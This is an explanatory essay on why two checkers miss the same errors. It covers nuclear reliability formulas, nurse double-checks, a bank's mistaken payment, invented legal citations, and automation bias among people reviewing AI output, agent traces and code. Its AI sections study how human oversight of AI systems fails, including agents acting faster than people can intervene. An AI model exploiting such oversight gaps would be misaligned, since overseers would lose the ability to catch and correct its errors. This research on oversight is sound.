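Two checkers are dependent if one is more likely to miss an error when the other has missed it. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants need to estimate how much more likely, because safety may depend on an inspector noticing that an operator left a valve closed. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for this, known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. If *N* is the second checker's normal miss rate, her miss rate after the first checker has missed an error is

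- (1 + 19*N*)/20 for low dependence,
- (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence.

Multiplying this by the first checker's miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss. If each checker working alone would miss 10% of errors, the results are as follows.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% |
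| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that a single formula covers all five levels:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*N*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence: 0 for zero, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. One way to read the formula is that the second checker automatically repeats a share *a* of the first checker's misses and judges the rest independently.

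Dependence between checkers matters more when the checkers are good. If each misses 1% of errors, two independent checkers both miss one error in 10,000. With high dependence, they both miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Yang and Park complain that the values of *a* never had a documented technical basis, though engineers have used them for more than 40 years. Swain and Guttmann do explain their choice, but they based it on judgement rather than data. They rejected one scale because it made joint failures implausibly rare and another because it made even low dependence too damaging. They advised analysts to use real data instead wherever it was available.

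Such data are still scarce. Yang and Park collected theirs from student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight example pairs of actions, they estimate *a* at about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, with both actions failing in one or two of them. Pairs that never failed together would have given an estimate of zero, so these examples probably overstate the typical dependence. They also concern successive actions by the same person rather than two people checking the same work. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model based on how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. For now, the THERP formulas are best used to see how much the benefit of a second checker depends on the assumption of independence.

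### Why two people miss the same error

A checker who trusts the person being checked expects to find nothing wrong. Swain and Guttmann write that an inspector who thinks an operator is reliable will often fail to "see" an error in plain view, but may take more care if he knows the operator is a novice. They estimated that in routine work a checker with a written list misses 10% of errors and a checker without one misses 20%. They lowered the estimate to 5% for an unusual, one-off check and to 1% for a check that involves taking measurements. They assumed that a person who reads out instructions while watching a colleague carry them out misses half of the colleague's errors. They based these figures on their own experience and on studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects.

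Errors are also rarer in the documents the first checker passes. In the example of 1,000 documents, they fall from 2% of the original pile to 0.4% of those passed. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a second checker who reads only the passed documents may do worse than the first even if nobody influences her.

Two checks can also fail together because they use the same faulty source. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician uses the same test equipment to adjust three instruments, so setting it up wrongly affects all three. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a faulty setup at 1% and assume that nine times in ten he becomes suspicious when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting. He then gets all three wrong once in a thousand times. If he instead had a separate 1% chance of misadjusting each instrument, he would get all three wrong once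 in a million times.

How someone repeats a calculation also affects whether he repeats his errors. A taxpayer who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom may read a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. Swain and Guttmann assume that the second attempt depends less on the first if he adds upwards, and that the arithmetic is independent if he starts afresh the next day. But if he misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misread it again.

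Two people with the same training may have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose each checker misses ten errors in 100. Five are of a kind that neither would recognise, and each checker misses another five at random from the remaining 95. Even if they work separately, both will miss about 5.3 errors on average (5 + 95 × (5/95)²). A third checker with the same training would reduce this only to about 5.0, so the organisation would do better to find someone with different knowledge.

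A second person may notice a discrepancy but defer to the first. If a junior nurse and a senior nurse calculate different doses, the junior nurse may assume that her own calculation is wrong. When each person relies on the other, neither may check properly. Staff rarely forget a specific spoken instruction. When they do, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor still believes they carried it out, because supervisors seldom check.

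People who know that someone will check their work may also take less care. Swain and Guttmann rejected the idea that this could make a checked worker less reliable than an unchecked one, and knew of no such case in the work they studied. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, the first person would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit, but only twice as many if the reviewer misses half.

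Additional checkers help less and less. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment at an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each. The three inspections together found about 75%, but would have found 83% if each had independently found 45% of the remaining defects. Inspections after the sixth found almost nothing new. Because these inspectors treated the experiment as a challenge, Swain and Guttmann expected less of staff doing routine work and advised analysts to count no more than two checkers.

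### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that this rule can produce very different checks. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the doctor's order herself before comparing results. In a "primed" check, she already knows the first nurse's answer, perhaps because he hands her a syringe and tells her it contains 5 milligrams, so she only has to agree.

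The largest recent test of this distinction comes from children's care. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The nurses nearly always carried out a required double-check but rarely did so independently. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Since few of the checks were independent, the study is much better evidence against primed checks than for or against independent ones.

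Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, much as Swain and Guttmann expected of one-off checks. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so the nurses who asked for them may have been more careful or had more time that day.

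Earlier studies do not settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of varying quality, ten of them observational. According to PSNet's entry of the same title, only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking, and none found a difference in harm to patients. Most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. A study that mixes primed and independent checks could easily miss a benefit from the independent ones.

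The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, similarly defended the practice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If the second check accounts for the whole difference, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that reached her, which is worse than the 55% in the table for high dependence. Based on Westbrook's timing, preventing one error would take roughly 124 hours of double-checking. This estimate is rough because the two studies took place on different wards and probably counted errors differently.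 In Westbrook's earlier Sydney study, observers found a clinical error in about a quarter of doses, so the older comparison probably recorded only a small share of the errors.

A signed double-check does not show what the nurses looked at. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the obstacles on real wards, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. A hospital with few nurses to spare might therefore require double-checks for fewer drugs and insist that those checks be independent. It should also plant some errors to measure how many a second nurse catches, since existing studies give little indication.

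### Three people and one wrong payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million instead, most of it the bank's own money. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a third, more senior, approved it.

The staff wanted the bank's software to pay the interest while sending the loan principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields on the screen, but the first person filled in only one. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the bank's case against lenders that refused to return the money, found that all three people believed one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning looked normal.

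If the second and third person had each independently missed 10% of errors, only 1% would have got past both. But they were almost certain to miss this one because they shared the same belief. Each could have studied the screen for another ten minutes and still reached the same conclusion. A fourth approver who had learned the software from the same colleagues would probably have agreed.

Someone who knew nothing about the three fields could have caught the error by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due. That check would have been more independent because it would not have relied on the staff's understanding of the software. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Furman ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep about $500 million, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

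### Two invented cases in a dispute over a dog

Opposing lawyers should be unusually independent checkers, because each gains from finding fault with the other's work. But this helps little if nobody checks, as in a California dispute over shared custody of a dog. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes how Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter rejecting a request from her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. His lawyer replied without pointing out that the cases did not exist, then cited them as real in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted.

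Either lawyer or the judge could have exposed the invented cases by looking them up. Instead, the cases probably became more convincing as they passed from one person to the next. A judge has some reason to doubt a case that only one side cites, but less when the other side appears to accept it, as the second lawyer did by repeating the cases in a draft order without checking them.

Torres Campos appealed, and in March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the cases. It still refused to help him, because his own lawyer had repeated the opposing lawyer's error by putting the cases in the proposed order without verifying them.

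Other courts have begun to hold the second lawyer partly responsible. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), another California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed them. A Minnesota court said it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York injury case, *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which the city's lawyer said she had read the opposing brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the city. This was a sensible way to divide her time, but it meant that she did not serve as a second checker of the whole brief.

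Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is a "slippery slope". He said lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citations only if something seemed wrong. That habit saves time, but it can miss invented cases that look ordinary. Looking up every citation is a better check because it does not depend on whether the lawyer trusts her opponent. But it takes more time, which her client may have to pay for, and it will not reveal that both lawyers have misunderstood a real case.

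## When a person checks an automated system

People check a machine less carefully when they trust it, much as a nurse checks a trusted colleague's doses less carefully. When a machine is nearly always right, the person checking it has little reason to expect an error and gets little practice in finding one.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of industrial automation. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but the operator then gets out of practice and loses track of what the process is doing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents. They argue that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most.

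Experiments that last an hour or two can measure whether people rely too much on a machine, but not how much skill they lose, because skills fade over months or years. In a 2010 review of this research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias. A complacent operator monitors the machine too little, typically because other tasks compete for her attention. Automation bias affects the decision she makes based on the machine's output or lack of output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where a professional follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, where she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her.

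A pharmacist who uses a program to check doses is complacent if she is busy on the phone and overlooks that the program has stopped working. She makes a commission error if it suggests a wrong dose and she dispenses it although the patient's chart contradicts it. She makes an omission error if it gives no warning and she passes a dose she would otherwise have questioned. A quieter room might make her less complacent, but it would help little if she has read the program's advice and believes it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

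### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

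Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That gap is averaged over all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores there by an average of about 28 points. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

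Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without AI advice, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

Another Pakistani trial did include unaided physicians. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that 58 physicians diagnosed six written cases and scored 71.4% on average with a language model but 42.6% without one. The physicians who received partly wrong advice from Qazi's team scored far above the unaided physicians in this trial. This comparison is only suggestive, because the doctors and probably the cases were different. Still, a hospital that read only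 the Qazi trial might withdraw a tool that was helping its doctors on balance.

Every physician in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped, only that it did not remove the problem.

Experienced people are also misled by an automated system's mistakes, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

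In these experiments the researchers deliberately made the advice wrong 30% or 50% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used the model's actual predictions. Pathologists gave 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and its prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one 477 times. Accuracy fell 32 times, and under a strict definition the pathologist adopted the model's error in only 12 of these.

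With the model's help, pathologists corrected about 15 diagnoses for every one that got worse. They harmfully adopted 12 of 120 wrong predictions, a much lower rate than in the mammogram experiment. That rate may understate how much they relied on the model, because bad advice could not harm a diagnosis that would have been wrong anyway. But the trial measured the tool's benefits as well as its harm, and a hospital needs to know both before it decides whether to use one.

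Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help and could not distinguish them better than chance. This counts against the doctors having copied the chatbot's output wholesale, though the notes would also look alike if the doctors had hardly used it.

### Drafts that look finished

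Doctors in the diagnosis experiments still had to give their own answer, whereas a doctor who receives a drafted reply can send it unchanged. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each of these adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, as Medical Economics reports, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

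The doctors therefore caught only 25% to 35% of the errors, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If real drafts contain errors less often, the low-prevalence effect should lead doctors to miss an even larger share of them. But the doctors knew that no patient would read these replies, so they may be more careful at work. The results also don't include an error rate for replies that doctors write themselves.

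*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at the New York hospital system that compared AI-generated and physician-written hospital summaries for 100 patients. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. Light editing was therefore a poor sign that a draft was accurate. The pilot also shows that a reviewer can catch errors that the first reader left in.

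Carefully correcting AI drafts takes up some of the time they are supposed to save. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a study drawing on 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors found that fixing AI mistakes can take up doctors' time. A hospital that expects drafts to save a lot of time may therefore be assuming that its doctors won't check them very much.

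### Explanations that persuade either way

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch more of a machine's errors when it explains its reasoning. In the study, 257 medical students in China chose a drug in 15 scenarios, each with five options and one right answer. They first divided 100 percentage points among the options according to how likely each seemed to be right, then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. The model was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on an earlier test of ten similar questions.

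Half of the students saw only the model's advice, and the other half also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighted by how often the model was right, they raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. On these figures, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 56% of the time.

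Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model explains wrong answers as fluently as right ones. They represent the effect by multiplying the weight that a student gives to the model's answer by

exp(*λq*),

where *q* is the quality of the explanation and *λ* is how strongly quality sways the student. A human adviser who is unsure tends to hesitate, which lowers *q* and warns the listener. If *q* is just as high for wrong answers, the explanation moves the student towards the model's answer in either case. The students revised their probabilities as if explained advice were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference but trusted both kinds too much.

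The students who lost the most were those best placed to catch an error, who knew the subject well and had suitable doubts about their answers. For them, explanations added 3.6 points when the model was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong. At the model's actual error rate, these students would have done slightly better without explanations. Showing probabilities did not help either. Wrong explanations subtracted 6.6 points when the model gave its two leading options with percentages, compared with 3.1 when it recommended one drug.

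The participants were students answering exam questions, whereas a practising doctor can examine the patient or order another test. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how an explanation affects error rates before relying on it as a safeguard.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it gives an answer, and any of them can go wrong. Many agents therefore keep a trace, a record of their plan, actions and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could use these traces to find errors. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for the user.

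In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault, the person and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. They also failed in 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant section. One participant, who had asked for a pizza, believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, when the cart held only two.

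The participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people tried it in the final study. They found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. This is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to look again.

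People who accepted wrong answers often justified this by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Summaries that emphasised the process made the problem worse, because an agent with a sensible plan can still carry out individual steps incorrectly.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for a similar problem in programming. They had 36 people complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and sometimes introduced one that the tests did not detect. People readily identified the faulty code when a test failed. They often missed the defects that the tests did not detect, and many of the people who missed them were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

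In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people adjust their checking to the stakes, the time available and how well the AI has done so far. One person described checking a system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is sensible if the system's record predicts how it will do on the next task. But the record includes only the errors that someone noticed, so a system that makes many unnoticed errors can still have an excellent record.

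Time pressure can also make the work harder to review. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four people after a two-day programming contest. All four wanted to check the AI's output, but one who normally asked for code in small pieces had let the AI write larger ones to save time. Four interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

### Paying someone to stay attentive

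A person who seldom finds errors when she checks has little reason to keep checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that the pay needed to keep people attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an AI system drafts documents and gets a share *p* of them wrong. Checking a document carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at *c*. If the draft contains an error, careful checking raises her chance of catching it by *g*. The employer cannot see how carefully she checks, so it pays her a bonus *b* for every document that turns out to be correct.

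Her effort makes a difference only if the draft is wrong and she catches the error because she looked carefully. The probability of this is *pg*, so checking raises her expected pay by *bpg*. She gains from checking only if this covers the cost of her effort:

*b* ≥ *c*/(*pg*).

With an effort cost of $1 and a detection gain of 0.8, the smallest sufficient bonus is as follows.

| AI error rate | Bonus per correct document |
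|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

The employer has to pay this bonus on almost every document, because almost every document is correct whether or not the checker looked at it. At an error rate of 10%, careful checking catches one extra error in every 12.5 documents and costs about $156 in bonuses. At 0.1%, it catches one extra error in every 1,250 documents and costs about $1.6 million.

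Paying only for the errors she catches would be far cheaper. She would earn $1,250 about once in 1,250 documents, or $1 per document on average. But the employer would have to verify each correction, and most people would want more than $1 per document if they might wait months for the first payment.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate bonus schemes might slow this growth, but the expected payment still rises without limit as AI errors approach zero, as long as pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct.

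Their solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of items whose right answers the employer already knows, and pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these. The share of planted errors replaces *p* in the condition. If 5% of the documents contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 is enough no matter how accurate the AI becomes, and the average cost is again about $1 per document. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the planted errors, and the employer has to remove any that she misses.

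These results apply to workers who put in effort only when the reward justifies it. Many doctors and engineers also care about their patients and products, so keeping them attentive may actually cost less. It may also cost more, because the students in Nairobi worked longer for a large bonus without getting many more answers right.

Knowledge at Wharton describes three choices for a manager who cannot afford the bonus: delay the adoption of AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The third choice has some support from an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI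 or none.

According to Bastani and Cachon's analysis, a better option is an AI system that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The reviewer can then focus on the weak areas, where *p* is high enough to make her effort worthwhile.

### More work than reviewers have time for

Even a well-motivated reviewer needs time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that people can properly review what an AI produces only if

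*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. Ten reviewers with 30 hours a week each have 300 hours, enough for 600 items at half an hour each. If 900 arrive, the reviewers must leave 300 unread or cut the time for each to 20 minutes.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has measured how much time each kind of item needs or how quickly detection falls when reviewers have less time. Frakes and Wasserman's study of US patent examiners gives some idea of the effect, though the examiners' work did not involve AI.

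If reviewers catch a share *d* of errors, the number that get through is *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of items submitted and *p* is the chance that an item contains an error. A more accurate AI lowers *p*, but if it also leads people to submit much more work, *V* rises and *d* may fall. The number of undetected errors can then grow even though each item is more likely to be correct.

Naito's main concern is growth. Suppose the total load *V* × *L* grows by a share *g* each year (no longer the detection gain), while capacity stays the same and starts at *s* times the load. Reviewers run out of time after

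ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*)

years. With twice the necessary capacity and a load that grows by 30% a year, this takes 2.6 years, and doubling the staff postpones it by only another 2.6. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, using features that a clerk can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application.

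The conclusion depends on load growing at a compound rate for years while capacity grows more slowly. Naito shows that the shortage never arises if capacity grows as fast as load, which better tools might achieve for a while. Evidence of sustained growth is limited. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month could be an exception. The argument also applies only where anyone may submit work, so it doesn't cover a hospital with a fixed number of patients, which can control its own load.

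At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, which comes close to a test of the condition. Yet engineers merged about the same share of changes as before and reversed no larger a share afterwards. That would be surprising if review had been catching many errors and then collapsed. Reviewers may have had time to spare, or the AI reviewer may have caught what they missed. There may also have been extra errors that nobody noticed.

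### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Asking for the person's answer first should therefore make the check more independent, but it does not remove the problem. Khanna's students all recorded their own views first, and wrong explanations still misled them.

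Answering before seeing the system's output also means doing the whole task. A radiologist who reads every scan before she sees the AI's result saves no reading time, but the hospital gets something closer to two separate opinions, and a list of the scans on which they differ.

Selective review saves more time. Suppose a reviewer has 50 hours for 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain errors, and the AI marks 200 as uncertain, including 15 of those 20. If she reads only the 200, she has 15 minutes for each instead of three, and the share with errors rises from 2% to 7.5%. The bonus needed to keep her attentive falls from $62.50 to about $17. If she catches 80% of the errors in the smaller pile, she finds 12. To find more by reading all 1,000 documents in the same time, she would have to catch more than 60% of the errors.

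*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* supports this approach with an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, and the best policy was to automate those cases. The experiment also complicates the usual account of automation bias, because people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall despite this drop in effort. The main reason was that they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement.

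Selective review misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence, such as the other five in the example. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models would give a patient unlike any they had trained on the same confidence score as a textbook case. An organisation should therefore also have someone read a random sample of the high-confidence cases to find out how many errors they contain.

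Lange and his colleagues developed BODHI, a framework meant to make models less overconfident. It raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. They have tested it only on written cases, and a model that asks better questions may still give wrong answers that doctors accept.

Results for better displays are weaker. The new interface for agent traces made people faster, but also more confident when they were wrong. Failed tests had a clearer benefit in the programming study, because people could see that something was wrong without having to suspect it first. An organisation may therefore gain more from writing tests than from rearranging the information a reviewer has to read, though tests only expose errors that somebody thought to test for.

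Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating staff before they tire, and regular practice without AI. Pauses might reduce what they call approval fatigue, in which users confirm so many requests that they stop reading them. Practice addresses the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Older research on automation supports these ideas, but the argument for using them with AI agents is still mostly by analogy.

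### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Such systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The law expects the people in charge of oversight to be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
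- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Checking separately is important because a second nurse adds little when she already knows the first one's answer.

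Knowing about automation bias provides only modest protection by itself. The physicians in Qazi's trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its weaknesses, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Being able to override an output helps only if the person notices that it is wrong, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues doubt that busy clinicians will. Naito objects that the article assumes reviewers have enough time, no matter how much the system produces.

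AI agents make it harder to stop a system in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can act faster than people can follow, and that an emergency switch or a rollback may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. Requiring approval for every step would restore control but remove much of the reason for using an agent. A company could instead require approval only for irreversible steps, so its staff would have fewer requests to read.

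Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could provide the training, information and authority that the article describes without knowing what share the overseer catches. It could estimate that share by planting errors and seeing how many the overseer finds, which is the kind of evidence Ben Green wanted from government agencies.

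## When an automated system checks a person

Some of these problems disappear when the machine checks the person instead. A program that compares every dose with the doctor's order does not get bored, and it applies the same rule at the end of a night shift as at the beginning. But it can only check the data it receives, and in most systems a person still has to act on what it finds.

Some automated checks use a hard stop, which compares a proposed action with a fixed rule and blocks anything that breaks it. It misses an error if nobody wrote a rule for it or if the rule sets too high a limit. It can also block correct work, and then people look for a way around it.

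A dismissible alert applies the same kind of rule but lets the person go ahead. It suits rules with many legitimate exceptions, though it fails when people get used to dismissing it.

An automated second reader analyses a whole case, such as a mammogram or a doctor's notes, and returns a score or a list of possible problems. The organisation can use this output to decide which cases people look at first and how many people look at each. If the program gives a low score to a case that contains an error, that case may get less human attention than it would have without the program.

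### Barcodes on drugs and wristbands

Many hospitals now use the barcodes that Lucian Leape suggested in 1994. The nurse scans the drug package and the patient's wristband, and the software warns her if they do not match the prescription.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an American teaching hospital while it was introducing a barcode system for medication. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses on units with and without barcodes, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 copied orders.

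| | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying the doctor's order | 6.1% | 0% |

Timing errors also fell by 27%, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. The hospital did not randomly choose which units got barcodes first, so other improvements may have contributed, but they would have to be large to explain the 41% fall in the main error rate.

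The copying errors presumably vanished because the new system took orders directly from the electronic record, which removed the copying step rather than checking it. The scanner checks whether the drug matches the order, so it would pass the unadjusted antibiotic in James Reason's example, which the doctor had ordered.

The check also depends on the nurse scanning the right things at the right moment. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) used observations of 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses departed from the scanning procedure for 3,633 of these doses (63%). Most often (1,307 cases) they broke the procedure outright, for example by not scanning at all. In another 1,017 cases the problem was with scanning the patient, for example because the patient had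 no wristband. Some nurses scanned drugs for several patients at once or ignored the computer's warnings.

An earlier analysis of the same observations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, and a scan can do little about a drug that the nurse never picks up, so this finding does not show that proper scanning would have prevented two-thirds of the errors. Some nurses may have both used workarounds and missed doses because they were too busy.

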